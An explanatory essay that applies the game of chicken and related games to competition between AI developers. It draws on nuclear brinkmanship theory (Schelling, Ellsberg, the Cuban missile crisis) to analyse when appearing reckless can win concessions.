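# The strategic value of appearing reckless in games of chicken over AI

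## What is a game of chicken?

The game of chicken is a model of conflict in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Two drivers speed towards each other. Each most wants the other to swerve, but would rather swerve than crash. A driver who swerves alone loses face as a "chicken", or coward. If neither swerves, both may die. Biologists call the same structure the hawk-dove game, in which two animals compete for something they cannot share.

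A driver who seems willing to crash has an advantage, because if the other driver believes it, they have good reason to swerve. The question is whether companies and governments can win concessions in the same way, by looking ready to risk a disaster such as permanent loss of control over AI. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, who lead competing companies, soon voiced support. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes one obstacle to such a slowdown: a company may keep going because it expects its competitors to carry on without it.

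### From the road to nuclear policy

The philosopher Bertrand Russell made the best-known comparison between chicken and nuclear politics. In *Common Sense and Nuclear Warfare* (1959), written to help prevent a large-scale war with hydrogen bombs, he objected to brinkmanship, US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles's term for deliberately creating a shared risk of disaster so that the other side yields first. Russell traced the policy to a sport in which two very fast cars start from opposite ends of a long straight road, each keeping the wheels of one side on the white line down the middle. He observed that people thought the sport immoral, although the players risked only their own lives, yet praised their own statesmen as wise and courageous for playing it with hundreds of millions of lives. He expected that sooner or later loss of face would seem worse than annihilation, and neither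 side would swerve.

Russell meant the comparison as a condemnation, but strategists used it to analyze conflict, above all the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued in the 1960s that running a shared risk can be a rational way to make an opponent back down. Their standard example became the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. *We haven't got but one more day* (Dixit, McAdams and Skeath, 2019) models the crisis as a game of chicken lasting thirteen days, with the risk of war rising each day.

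### Payoffs and equilibria

In the AI version of the game, the drivers are two AI developers, A and B. Each can race (develop AI at full speed) or pause (stop or slow down for safety). A developer stands firm if it keeps racing whatever its rival does, and yields if it pauses while its rival races. A payoff is a number for how much a player values an outcome, counting everything that player cares about. In each cell below, A's payoff comes first.

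| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **A races** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Each side gets 1 if it races alone, 0 if both pause, −1 if it yields, and −10 if both race. Dixit and colleagues use similar payoffs for the missile crisis, with 1 for winning, −1 for conceding, and a loss of between 0 and 10 for catastrophe.

The −10 can reflect a risk of disaster in a mutual race rather than a certainty. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, draw on surveys of AI researchers and assume that racing carries a 15% chance of catastrophe. At that rate, if surviving a mutual race were worth 0, a payoff of −10 would mean that disaster is about 67 times as bad as the lone racer's prize is good. Two developers can therefore put different numbers in that cell because they disagree about how likely disaster is or how bad it would be.

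The table assumes that either side can prevent disaster by pausing, which may not be true of AI. In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), one side's decision to wait does not change the likelihood of a global catastrophe.

A player's best response is the move that has the highest payoff, given the other player's move. If B pauses, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by pausing, so A should race. If B races, A gets −10 by racing and −1 by pausing, so A should pause. The same holds for B, so each developer wants to do the opposite of what the other does.

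An outcome is a Nash equilibrium if neither player could do better by changing only its own move. Both pausing is not an equilibrium, because either developer could raise its payoff from 0 to 1 by racing. Both racing is not one either, because either developer could raise its payoff from −10 to −1 by pausing. The two remaining outcomes, in which one developer races and the other pauses, are both equilibria.

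*Symmetry warrants rational cooperation by co-action in Social Dilemmas* (2015) counts a further equilibrium, in which the players leave their moves to chance. Game theorists call it the mixed equilibrium. Suppose B races with probability p. A's average payoffs are then:

- from racing, 1 × (1 − p) − 10 × p, which comes to 1 − 11p
- from pausing, 0 × (1 − p) − 1 × p, which comes to −p

These are equal when p is 1/10. If B races 10% of the time, A does equally well by racing or pausing, so A has no reason to depart from racing 10% of the time itself. The same holds for B. Both developers then pause 81% of the time, exactly one races 18% of the time, and both race 1% of the time. Each averages −0.1. They would average 0, with no risk of disaster, if both always paused, or if a fair coin decided who yields and the loser kept to the result.

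The 10% figure depends on how bad the disaster is. With −5 in the bottom right cell, each side would race 20% of the time, and both would race 4% of the time. With −100, each would race 1% of the time, and both would race once in ten thousand rounds. These percentages aren't forecasts of how people behave; in experiments with a single round of chicken, players have cooperated about half the time.

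### Why the contest is over who yields

Outside the bottom right cell, the two payoffs add up to zero, so once the developers have avoided disaster, whatever one gains the other loses. Both would welcome an equilibrium in which one of them yields, but each wants the other to yield.

The theory does not settle which player will yield. Roussel and colleagues illustrate this with two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would both rather be together than apart. Meeting at either shop is stable, so something other than the payoffs has to determine which one they choose. Animals often settle contests by possession, with the owner of a territory fighting and the intruder retreating. But in one species of spider, the occupant leaves when an intruder appears, and that convention is just as stable because it only requires both animals to follow it.

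Where no convention exists, each side has to base its move on a guess about what the other will do. By the sum above, A does better to race if it thinks the chance of B racing is below 10%, and better to pause if it thinks the chance is higher. B can therefore give A reason to pause by appearing more than 10% likely to race, even if A isn't certain that it will. But A can do the same to B, and if both sides bind themselves to race to be convincing, both end up with −10.

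### Two games that resemble chicken

People call many kinds of competition races, but their payoffs differ. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of scenarios for testing the safety of AI models, treats brinkmanship as chicken, races for capability as a prisoner's dilemma, and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. The three games differ in how players rank the possible outcomes, and that ranking also determines what appearing reckless can achieve.

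In a prisoner's dilemma, each side likes racing alone best, then both pausing, then both racing, and yielding least. In chicken, yielding is better than both racing. Changing the −10 in the table to −0.5 would turn the game into a prisoner's dilemma, because a mutual race would then be better than yielding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) tells the usual story of two suspects. Each is better off confessing whatever the other does, so both confess and end up worse off than if both had kept silent. Two developers in a prisoner's dilemma likewise both race, though both would prefer that neither did. Looking reckless gains nothing in a single round, since a rival that expects a race will race too.

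In a stag hunt, each side most wants both to pause and least wants to yield while the other races, with racing alone and racing together in between. The name comes from a fable about two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives each hunter 4 for a shared stag, 3 for a hare, and 0 for hunting the stag without a partner. Hunting stag together and hunting hare separately are both equilibria. A hunter who thinks the partner is equally likely to hunt stag or hare expects 2 from the stag and 3 from the hare, and so hunts hare. Among developers with payoffs in this order, looking reckless backfires because it gives a rival that was willing to pause a reason to race.

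Believing that a rival will race is therefore a reason to pause only in chicken. The game that best describes competition over AI may differ from one pair of rivals to another.

### Who the players are

The payoffs depend on whether the players are companies or governments. Fudenberg and Koh study two profit-maximising firms, and in their model a disaster harms a firm only by ending its future profits. They note that pausing would be easier to sustain if the firms also counted the losses to society, and they think their results might apply to competition between the United States and China. Roussel and colleagues model the players as states, which they assume care mainly about survival, prosperity and their position in the international system. The same disaster could have a payoff of −10 for a government but be much less bad for a company that would go bankrupt anyway if it lost the race.

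The people who make decisions for a company or government may disagree. Dixit and colleagues argue that each side in the missile crisis was a coalition of players with different aims and information. President Kennedy's advisers split 11 to 6 in a straw vote between a naval blockade and an air strike. Without the president's knowledge, General Curtis LeMay of the US Air Force sent nuclear bombers past their usual turnaround points so that Soviet radar would detect them. This made the United States look more reckless than Kennedy was.

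Outsiders can also misjudge who is in charge. During the crisis the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, sent Kennedy a conciliatory letter and then a tougher one. The Presidium, the top Soviet decision-making body, had discussed and approved both, but Kennedy's advisers concluded that hard-liners had forced the tougher letter on Khrushchev, or even that he had lost control of his government. A rival trying to understand an AI company's intentions faces a similar problem, since the chief executive, the board and the investors may each want something different.

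### Risk tolerance, commitment and appearance

It is easy to run together three different properties of a player in such a contest.

Risk tolerance is how high a chance of disaster an actor will accept for a given prize. It is part of what the actor wants. Suppose A minds disaster less than most, so a mutual race is worth −2 to it instead of −10. A will then race unless it thinks the chance of B racing is above 50%. If A lost less from a mutual race than the 1 it loses by yielding, it would never yield. Dixit and colleagues assume that 10% of the possible leaders on each side in 1962 were this hard-line, but they call the figure a guess. A developer that thinks disaster unlikely may race just as readily, but it does so because of its forecast, so its choice is little evidence of its risk tolerance.

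Commitment is a step that removes an actor's option to yield or penalizes yielding. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window cannot swerve, even if terrified of crashing. In the table, suppose A signs contracts under which it would lose an additional 10 if it paused. It would then lose 11 by yielding, compared with 10 in a mutual race. A would therefore race even against a rival certain to race, although it fears disaster as much as before. Commitment can change the rival's behavior only if the rival knows about it. In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a machine that will automatically destroy the world after an attack, but it deters nobody because the Soviets delay announcing it.

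Appearing reckless means leading others to believe that one will accept a high chance of disaster, whether or not this is true. A cautious company can do this by bluffing. If a company is willing to gamble with everyone's future but constantly talks about safety, its rival may see no reason to yield to it.

The Soviet leadership in 1962 looked much more reckless than it was. Khrushchev called the American blockade "banditry" and announced that his ships would ignore it. But before Kennedy announced the blockade on television, the Presidium had decided not to let the crisis lead to war, and it ordered the ships carrying missiles to stop or turn around. The Americans did not know about that decision.

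## Why can a visible willingness to accept disaster win concessions?

A threat to bring on a disaster is weak because whoever carries it out suffers too. In a public lecture in Boston in March 1959, published as *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), the economist Daniel Ellsberg described a game in which a victim can resist or comply and a threatener can accept the result or punish. Punishing usually harms the threatener, so the victim has reason to doubt the threat. Ellsberg listed four ways to overcome this doubt: threateners can bind themselves irrevocably, put up a forfeit that they lose if they back down, leave the victim unsure what would be rational, or appear irrational. He thought that Hitler went further and actually was irrational.

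The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn combined several of these methods in one example. In *On Escalation* (1965), he defined escalation as a "competition in risk-taking" (quoted in The New York Review of Books) and compared it to chicken. His skillful driver arrives visibly drunk, wears glasses too dark to see through, and throws the steering wheel out of the window once the car is moving fast. The driver wins if his opponent is watching, but Kahn recognized that the opponent might not be looking or might have had the same idea.

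### Ways of making the threat believable

Throwing away the steering wheel is the clearest case, because the driver can no longer swerve. Schelling explained why this works in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and in "The Art of Commitment", a chapter of his *Arms and Influence* (1966). Suppose an army has a bridge behind it, and its enemy expects it to retreat if pressed. The enemy will keep advancing, and once a clash is imminent, retreating may well be the army's sensible choice. If the army burns the bridge, it can't retreat even if it wants to, so the enemy has to decide what to do about an opponent that can only fight.

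Schelling compared this kind of standoff to the legal doctrine of "last clear chance", which holds a party responsible for an accident if it could still have prevented it when the other party no longer could. When both sides dread a collision, the advantage goes to whoever leaves the last clear chance to the other. The Greek commander Xenophon placed his troops with an impassable ravine behind them when he wanted to discourage an attack. When he had to attack a hill, he left its defenders a way to escape.

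A forfeit works similarly, but it makes yielding painful rather than impossible. In 1955 the US Congress passed a resolution on defending Formosa, now Taiwan. Schelling thought its main purpose was to stake so much American prestige on the island that the United States could not bear to abandon it. He added that if Congress had passed such a resolution for every small piece of the world, nobody would have taken any of them seriously.

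Commitment of this kind is hard to arrange when the threatened act is nuclear war, since few people would believe that a government would calmly choose it over a smaller loss. Schelling's answer, in a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* with the same name, was "the threat that leaves something to chance". The threatener starts a process that might get out of control, without claiming that it would choose disaster. West Berlin was his main example. The 7,000 American soldiers there could not have stopped the Soviet army, but their deaths would have made it very hard for the United States to stay out of the war. Uncertainty about exactly what would follow was enough to deter an attack.

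The payoffs from the previous section show why a risk is easier to believe than a certainty. A developer that yields gets −1, so it would not choose a certain disaster, which gives it −10. But if it can make its rival yield by running a 5% risk of disaster, its average payoff is 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10, or 0.45, which is better than −1. The rival can believe the developer would take that risk without believing that anyone wants the disaster. Human weakness can also add to the risk. The political scientists Reid Pauly and Rose McDermott argue that emotion makes leaders' behavior in a nuclear crisis less predictable than a calculation of costs and benefits would suggest.

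A threatener can also seem not to understand the danger, or not to mind it. Schelling borrowed an example from Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*, in which a chemist walks safely past the London police because he carries explosives and keeps his hand on the detonator. The chemist explains that the explosives protect him only because the police believe he would use them. Ellsberg devoted another of his 1959 lectures, "The Political Uses of Madness", to how Hitler used the appearance of irrationality, according to an Institute for Public Accuracy commentary on the "madman theory".

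Seeming not to understand also weakens the other side's threats. Schelling recalled that British and American diplomats in the early 1950s struggled with Mohammad Mossadegh, the Iranian prime minister, who wore pajamas and reportedly wept. They could not tell whether he understood their warnings about what his policies would do to Iran. A threat has no effect on someone who can't hear it, understand it or control themselves, so the other side may not bother to make it.

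Schelling did not recommend this method to his own government, though he granted that displays of temper could work. In 1959 Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the West sent tanks to defend its position in Berlin, Soviet rockets would fly "automatically", and his colleagues repeated the word in chorus. But Schelling thought that a government with a reputation for responsibility could not keep up such an act for long, and that actually becoming fanatical would be a large sacrifice to make for being believed. He was more sympathetic to a milder version, in which a country that can't promise to react to every small provocation may still discourage them by sometimes reacting unreasonably, much as an occasional booby trap can partly substitute for a fence.

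The remaining method is to cut off communication. In an example from *The Strategy of Conflict*, two parachutists have landed far apart and need to meet, but neither wants to walk. One announces a position over the radio, adds that the set can send but not receive, and waits. The other cannot argue and has to walk. Some governments have issued orders with a similar effect. Schelling cited a 1949 Norwegian directive that told officers to mobilize after an armed attack whether or not the government ordered it, and to treat any order to stop as false. An attacker could then gain little by frightening the government into surrender. Schelling thought the Norwegians mainly meant the directive to maintain discipline and morale, but he saw that it might also deter an attack. He also called such arrangements quite dangerous.

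### Critical risk

All of these methods aim to raise the other side's estimate of the chance that the threatener will stand firm. The estimate may not have to rise far. With the payoffs in the table, A does better to pause once it thinks B is more than 10% likely to race. That threshold is A's critical risk, the highest probability that the rival stands firm at which a player still prefers to stand firm. It depends on what racing gains A if B pauses, which is 1, and on what racing costs A if B races, which is 9, the difference between −10 and −1:

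critical risk = gain from standing firm against a rival that yields ÷ (that gain + extra loss from disaster compared with yielding) = 1 ÷ (1 + 9) = 10%

B can make A yield even if A thinks B is probably bluffing. Suppose A believes there is an 11% chance that B is a never-stop type, a player who keeps racing whatever the rival does, and an 89% chance that B is an ordinary developer. Even if an ordinary B would certainly pause, A's expected payoff would be −0.21 from racing and −0.11 from pausing. If an ordinary B might also race, racing is even worse for A.

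The term "critical risk" comes from Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, where it applies to a different decision, whether the Soviet Union should strike first. The Soviet critical risk was the probability of an American nuclear attack above which the Soviets would prefer to do so. Looking dangerous makes disaster more likely in that game, because each side wants to strike if it expects the other to. Ellsberg therefore wanted the United States to lower the Soviet estimate of the chance of an American attack, and to raise the Soviet critical risk by basing American missiles where a surprise attack could not destroy them. Looking reckless can help in chicken because each side wants to yield if it expects the other to stand firm.

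Suspicion below the critical risk of 10% may achieve nothing. Suppose A thinks there is a 4% chance that B is a never-stop type. In the mixed equilibrium, A must still expect B to race 10% of the time overall, so an ordinary B races about 6% of the time instead of 10% to offset the never-stop type. Its average payoff stays at −0.1. The equilibrium in which A races and an ordinary B yields also survives. Once the suspicion passes 10%, both equilibria disappear. A then does best to pause whatever an ordinary B would do, so an ordinary B can race without danger.

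### Why a known taste for risk can backfire

Minding disaster less than most people do is a less reliable advantage than being unstoppable. Suppose everyone knows that A would lose only 3 in a mutual race, while B would still lose 10. A's critical risk is now 1 ÷ (1 + 2), or one third. In the mixed equilibrium A wins less often, even though its smaller loss would seem to help it.

| | Mutual race costs each 10 | Mutual race costs A 3 and B 10 |
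|---|---|---|
| A's critical risk | 10% | 33.3% |
| Chance that A races | 10% | 10% |
| Chance that B races | 10% | 33.3% |
| A races alone | 9% | 6.7% |
| B races alone | 9% | 30% |
| Both race | 1% | 3.3% |
| A's average payoff | −0.1 | −0.33 |
| B's average payoff | −0.1 | −0.1 |

A player chooses at random only if racing and pausing are equally good for it. A now minds a mutual race less, so that is true for A only if B races a third of the time. B's payoffs haven't changed, so it is true for B only if A still races 10% of the time. The chance of disaster more than triples, and A's boldness leaves only A worse off.

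This strange result is not a reliable forecast, because the mixed equilibrium is fragile. If B came to suspect that A would race slightly more than 10% of the time, B would always pause, and A would then always race. A small change in expectations is enough to move the players to one of the two equilibria in which only one of them yields, and A's known boldness could cause that change. If each developer initially guesses that the other is 20% likely to race, A races and B pauses, because 20% is below A's critical risk and above B's. The same is true of any shared guess between 10% and 33%. The economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten used similar reasoning to develop a general rule for choosing between equilibria, called risk dominance, which also selects the outcome in which A races.

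Known risk tolerance therefore helps only if it changes which outcome the players expect. If B still expects A to yield, for example because A has yielded before, B will race, and A will do better by yielding (−1) than by racing (−3).

### Reputations for being obstinate

Players often don't know whether their opponent is obstinate, and even a small doubt about this can change everyone's behavior. In *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982), David Kreps and Robert Wilson analyzed a chain store that faces a possible competitor in one town after another. A price war costs the store more than it earns in that town. If everyone knows that the store is sensible, competitors enter everywhere and the store never fights.

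Kreps and Wilson then added a small chance that the store simply likes to fight. A sensible store now has reason to fight early, because backing down even once would reveal that it is sensible. Suppose each competitor will stay out if it thinks a fight is more than 10% likely. In the last town, the competitor stays out only if the chance that the store likes to fight is above 10%. With two towns left, a chance above 1% is enough, and with three left, a chance above 0.1%.

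A reputation can thus grow from almost nothing when many encounters are still to come. The store can survive a price war, but a player in chicken can't build a reputation by going through a disaster that ends the game. It has to build one in smaller disputes or near misses, which are weaker evidence of what it would do when everything was at stake.

In chicken, too, both sides can pretend to be obstinate. Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul modeled this in *Bargaining and Reputation* (2000). Each bargainer in their model has a small chance of being a type that demands a fixed share and never accepts less, and ordinary bargainers imitate that type. The two sides then wait for each other to concede. An ordinary bargainer might give in at any moment, so the longer one side holds out, the more its opponent suspects that it really is obstinate. The weaker bargainer is the one whose reputation would grow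 too slowly, either because it seemed less obstinate to begin with or because its opponent is more patient. It makes up for this by sometimes giving in at the very start. If the two are evenly matched, an ordinary bargainer on either side can expect no more than it would have got by conceding immediately, because the delay uses up whatever it could gain by holding out.

*War with Crazy Types* (Acharya and Grillo, 2015) applies similar ideas to war. In its introductory example, country A can attack or keep the peace. If A attacks, country B can surrender or retaliate, and if B retaliates, A chooses between an armistice and total war. An ordinary A would always choose the armistice. B knows this and would retaliate, so A keeps the peace.

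Suppose there is a 1% chance that A is a "crazy type" that always attacks and always chooses total war. In one version of the example, B gets 1 by surrendering, 1.1 from an armistice and 0 from total war. Compared with surrendering, retaliating could gain B 0.1 or lose it 1, so its critical risk is 0.1 ÷ 1.1, or about 9%. An ordinary A attacks about 10% of the time. At that rate, an attack raises B's estimate of the chance that A is crazy from 1% to about 9%, which leaves B indifferent between surrendering and retaliating. B then retaliates about 91% of the time.

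The chance of war is about 10%, ten times the chance that A is crazy, and in more than 90% of those wars both countries are sane. A gains nothing by pretending to be crazy, because B retaliates so often that A does equally well by attacking or keeping the peace.

In Acharya and Grillo's full model, either country may be crazy, and whether pretending to be crazy helps depends on what each believes at the start. When both countries are unlikely to be crazy, each sometimes pretends and neither benefits. Each would do better if it could promise to pretend less often, but nobody would believe the promise. As a country's own chance of being crazy rises, it eventually benefits from pretending every time. If its opponent seems likely enough to be crazy, a country may give up pretending altogether because escalation is too dangerous. A country therefore has the most to gain from acting crazy when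 others already half suspect that it is and everyone believes its opponent is sane.

### Bidding with risk

In a crisis, both sides can usually raise the danger a little at a time and see how the other responds. The political scientist Robert Powell modeled brinkmanship this way in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory* (1990). His model resembles an auction in which each side either bids a higher risk of disaster or quits and loses the dispute.

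Powell defined a side's resolve as the highest risk it would run to win instead of giving in. With the payoffs from the table, winning is worth 1, giving in is worth −1 and disaster is worth −10. Winning is 2 better than giving in and 11 better than disaster, so a developer would accept a risk of up to 2/11, or about 18%. This is higher than the critical risk of 10% because a developer deciding whether to race could still get 0 if both paused, whereas a developer whose rival is already racing would get −1 by giving in.

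A developer that would lose only 3 from disaster would accept a risk of up to 2/4, or 50%. If both sides knew these numbers, the cautious developer would see that it would be outbid and give in immediately, so neither would run any risk. Being known to accept more risk is an advantage in this game, unlike in the mixed equilibrium, because the cautious side can watch the bidding and stop.

Real opponents don't know each other's limits. Each has a reason to raise the risk a little further in the hope that the other is near its limit, and the more resolute side can lose if it overestimates its opponent and quits too early. In Dixit and colleagues' model of the missile crisis, both sides were unsure how hard-line the other was. Appearing reckless is most useful under this kind of uncertainty because it can end the contest early if it is convincing, though otherwise the opponent raises the risk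 again.

### What a commitment needs in order to work

A commitment achieves nothing if the other side misses it. In 1950, as American forces advanced through North Korea, China tried to warn that it would fight if they occupied the whole country. The Americans did not receive the warning, did not understand it, or did not believe it, and they kept advancing. Schelling remarked that after such a failure it is hard to tell whether the transmitter or the receiver was too weak.

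The other side must also believe the commitment will hold. Schelling thought the Soviet Union would always suspect the United States of looking for a way to give the Soviets what his children called "one more chance". Loopholes encourage this suspicion. The West had a clear obligation to hold West Berlin, where its troops were, and the Soviets did not invade. Its obligation to the city as a whole was vague, and when the Berlin Wall went up, the West decided it didn't have to respond. Even a firm commitment has a threshold below which nobody would act on it, and a rival can advance in steps too small to cross that threshold. Schelling compared this to a child told not to go into the water who begins by dangling his feet in it.

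The advantage belongs to whoever commits first. If one driver has already thrown away the steering wheel, a second driver who does the same makes a crash certain. It also matters whether the other side has already begun the action the threat is meant to prevent or reverse. Schelling called a threat meant to stop someone from starting something deterrence, and coined the word "compellence" for a threat meant to make someone act. In his example, a driver who parks across a road can simply wait while an approaching driver decides whether to hit the car. To make the parked driver move, the approaching driver must come too fast to stop but still leave the parked driver time to get out of the way.

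Making a rival developer pause when it is already racing is compellence. The demand needs a deadline and a clear account of what would satisfy it, whereas someone making a deterrent threat can wait indefinitely for the other side to cross a line. The threatener must also be able to carry out the threat without destroying what it wants. Schelling gave the example of a film in which a pirate captain holds a knife to a prisoner's throat to learn where some money is hidden. The mate laughs because a dead prisoner can't tell them anything, and the prisoner knows it.

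Finally, a threat needs an assurance, a believable promise that the danger will end if the other side yields. "One more step and I shoot" works only if the other person believes that stopping will keep them from being shot. Schelling learned this at home, where he sometimes used vague hints of his own anger to keep his children in order. The hints stopped working when one child pointed out that he was already angry, since obeying could no longer prevent it.

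The formula for critical risk shows why a threat works better when the rival is assured that yielding will bring safety. The table gives a developer −1 for yielding, which assumes that its rival can race on alone fairly safely. Suppose B believes that A would race on so carelessly that yielding would leave B with an average of −6. Disaster is then only 4 worse than yielding, and B's critical risk rises from 10% to 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 20%. If B thought that yielding would make it no safer at all, its critical risk would be 100%, and no threat could make it yield. Winning by looking reckless is therefore difficult, because the behavior that makes the threat believable also gives the rival reason to doubt that yielding will bring safety.

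### When both sides commit at once

One reader of *Thomas Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, a discussion of the book on the forum LessWrong, asked what happens to the parachutists with the broken radio if both have read the book. Each sits and waits for the other to walk. In a game of chicken, it is fatal if both players wait for the other to yield.

The possibility of commitment can therefore make both players worse off. Suppose that A and B each decide in private whether to commit to racing, and that both decisions then become public. A developer that commits alone gets 1, and its rival yields and gets −1. If both commit, each gets −10. If neither does, they play the original game, in which each averages −0.1 in the mixed equilibrium. Deciding whether to commit is thus another game of chicken. The gain from committing alone is 1.1 and the extra loss if both commit is 9, so the critical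 risk is 1.1 ÷ (1.1 + 9), or about 11%, which is also how often each developer commits in this game's mixed equilibrium. Counting the cases in which neither commits but both race anyway, the chance of disaster is about 2%, twice what it was when nobody could commit, and each developer averages −0.2 instead of −0.1.

Ellsberg saw the same problem in the dispute over Berlin. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Ellsberg Weighs Crisis in Berlin*, he argued in his fourth lecture that each side had to try to corner the other with threats without committing itself to armed conflict. A player who only looks committed can still swerve. If A and B are both ordinary developers, and each thinks there is more than a 10% chance that the other is a never-stop type, both will pause, so neither bluff wins anything or causes a disaster.

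## When is competition over AI a game of chicken?

A driver who swerves prevents the crash, but an AI developer that pauses may not prevent a disaster, because its rival can keep racing and cause one alone. The value of yielding therefore depends on how much safer the world is with one developer racing instead of two.

### Two risks of disaster

Let q1 be the chance of disaster if one side races, and q2 the chance if both do. Winning is worth 1, losing −1, a joint pause 0 and disaster −10. If both race and avoid disaster, each is equally likely to win, so their gains and losses average 0. These numbers are an illustration and come from no published model. The average payoffs are:

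- from racing alone, (1 − q1) − 10q1, which comes to 1 − 11q1
- from yielding, −(1 − q1) − 10q1, which comes to −1 − 9q1
- from both racing, −10q2

Small changes in the two risks are enough to change the game.

| Risk if one races | Risk if both race | Racing alone | Yielding | Both racing | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | 0.45 | −1.45 | −3 | Chicken |
| 5% | 10% | 0.45 | −1.45 | −1 | Prisoner's dilemma |
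| 20% | 22% | −1.2 | −2.8 | −2.2 | Stag hunt |
| 20% | 40% | −1.2 | −2.8 | −4 | Pausing is always best |

If the risk of disaster is 5% when one developer races and 30% when both do, each would like to race alone but would rather yield than have both race. The critical risk is 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 1.55), or 22.5%, so a developer has to seem more than 22.5% likely to race before its rival will yield. In the original table, where yielding removed all danger, the threshold was 10%. Here, a developer that yields is still in danger if its rival races. In the mixed equilibrium, the chance of disaster is about 3.3%, and more than half of that comes from cases in which only one developer races.

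If a second racer raises the risk only from 5% to 10%, yielding is worse than a mutual race, so looking reckless gains nothing.

With risks of 20% and 22%, neither developer wants to race alone, but each would race if the other did. Each does better by pausing if it thinks the chance that its rival will pause is more than one third. So if a developer convinces its rival that it will probably race, the rival will race too, and they end up in a race that neither wanted.

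With risks of 20% and 40%, a developer should pause regardless of what its rival does. Racing could make the rival yield, but the developer would still do worse, averaging −1.2 instead of the 0 it gets from a joint pause.

Chicken therefore requires a lone race to be fairly safe and a mutual race to be much more dangerous. With these payoffs, q1 must be below 1/11 (about 9%), or nobody would want to race alone. And q2 must be above 10% + 0.9 × q1, or nobody would want to yield. If q1 is 5%, for example, q2 must be above 14.5%. Whenever both conditions hold, q2 is more than twice q1. That remains true however bad the disaster is, as long as losing is exactly as bad as winning is good.

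### If a second racer adds no risk

Suppose the chance of disaster is q whether one side races or both do. If the rival races, yielding gives a payoff of −1 − 9q and racing gives −10q. Yielding is worse by 1 − q, which is more than zero unless disaster is certain. The game therefore cannot be chicken, which requires yielding to be better than a mutual race.

If a second racer would not make disaster more likely, a developer has no reason to yield even to a rival that will never stop, however bad the disaster would be. Raising the harm from 10 to 1,000 does not favor yielding, because the developer is equally likely to suffer it whether it yields or races. Yielding only changes what happens if there is no disaster, when it turns an even chance of winning into a certain loss. Recklessness can therefore win a concession only where the rivalry itself adds risk.

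Some published models make this assumption. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 LessWrong post, assumes that whichever side builds superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, runs the same risk of disaster from losing control of it. It also assumes that the sides are equally likely to win the race and that losing the race is as bad as winning is good. When the risk of disaster is low, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Above a threshold, it becomes a stag hunt, because racing alone is no longer better than a joint pause. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%. The post notes that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance of disaster at 10% or more, and argues that AI leaders take the danger seriously enough for an agreement to be feasible.

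In a reply to a reader, the post's author considers what would happen if the loser's AI could also cause a disaster. Each side might then do best to pause whatever the other did. The added risk from the loser's AI makes mutual racing more dangerous, but not by enough to produce chicken. If each system had an independent 5% chance of causing disaster, the chance that at least one did would be 9.75%, slightly less than double. For the game to be chicken, competition would also have to make the developers more careless or create a new danger, such as war.

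*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by the policy research organization RAND, makes a similar assumption. It models two countries developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Each country chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to safety. The country that gets AGI first receives a benefit, A, and the other receives a smaller benefit, B. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the danger of catastrophe.

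Accelerating against a slow rival therefore raises a country's expected benefit by (0.5 − x)(A − B). The game is a prisoner's dilemma if that gain is larger than the cost c, and a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, if it is smaller. For example, if A is 10, B is 2 and x is 25%, the gain is 0.25 × 8, or 2, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma when c is 1 and a stag hunt when c is 3.

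In both games, a country that expects its rival to accelerate wants to accelerate too, because the rival's acceleration already exposes both countries to the full harm. Looking reckless can therefore only provoke a race. Abraham and colleagues mention chicken in an appendix but dismiss it as unrealistic for AGI, because it would require conditions such as a faster race benefiting society instead of endangering it.

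That conclusion depends on c being the same whether one country accelerates or both do. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if two racers created more risk than one. RAND's model becomes a game of chicken if, for example, the gain stays at 2 but c is 1 when one country accelerates and 4 when both do. Accelerating against a slow rival is still worthwhile, because the country gains 2 and loses 1. Against a fast rival, accelerating also gains 2 but raises c from 1 to 4, so the country would rather yield.

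Abraham and colleagues also model the contest over many rounds, in any of which AGI might arrive, with smaller benefits from AI along the way. Restraint is easier to sustain if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round and if slow development brings large benefits in the meantime. It can also help if each country threatens to accelerate permanently once the other does. Unlike recklessness in chicken, this threat is conditional. A country that makes it will race only if its rival races first, which gives the rival a reason to keep pausing.

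### Does rivalry more than double the danger?

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn that a country that races to superintelligence could be overtaken, trigger a war, or lose control of the AI. They expect competition to weaken safety practices and regulation. They also think it could encourage countries to automate decisions about nuclear weapons and leave each side unsure how strong the other is. All of this is reason to think q2 is higher than q1, though Rendall et al. don't estimate by how much.

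Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, explain one way speed could increase the danger. If racing makes AI progress twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use each generation of AI for safety work before a more capable one replaces it, so they can expect to have made less progress on safety by the time AI reaches any given level of ability. Tests for dangerous behavior also become less useful, because a developer that can't risk stopping can do little about a bad result.

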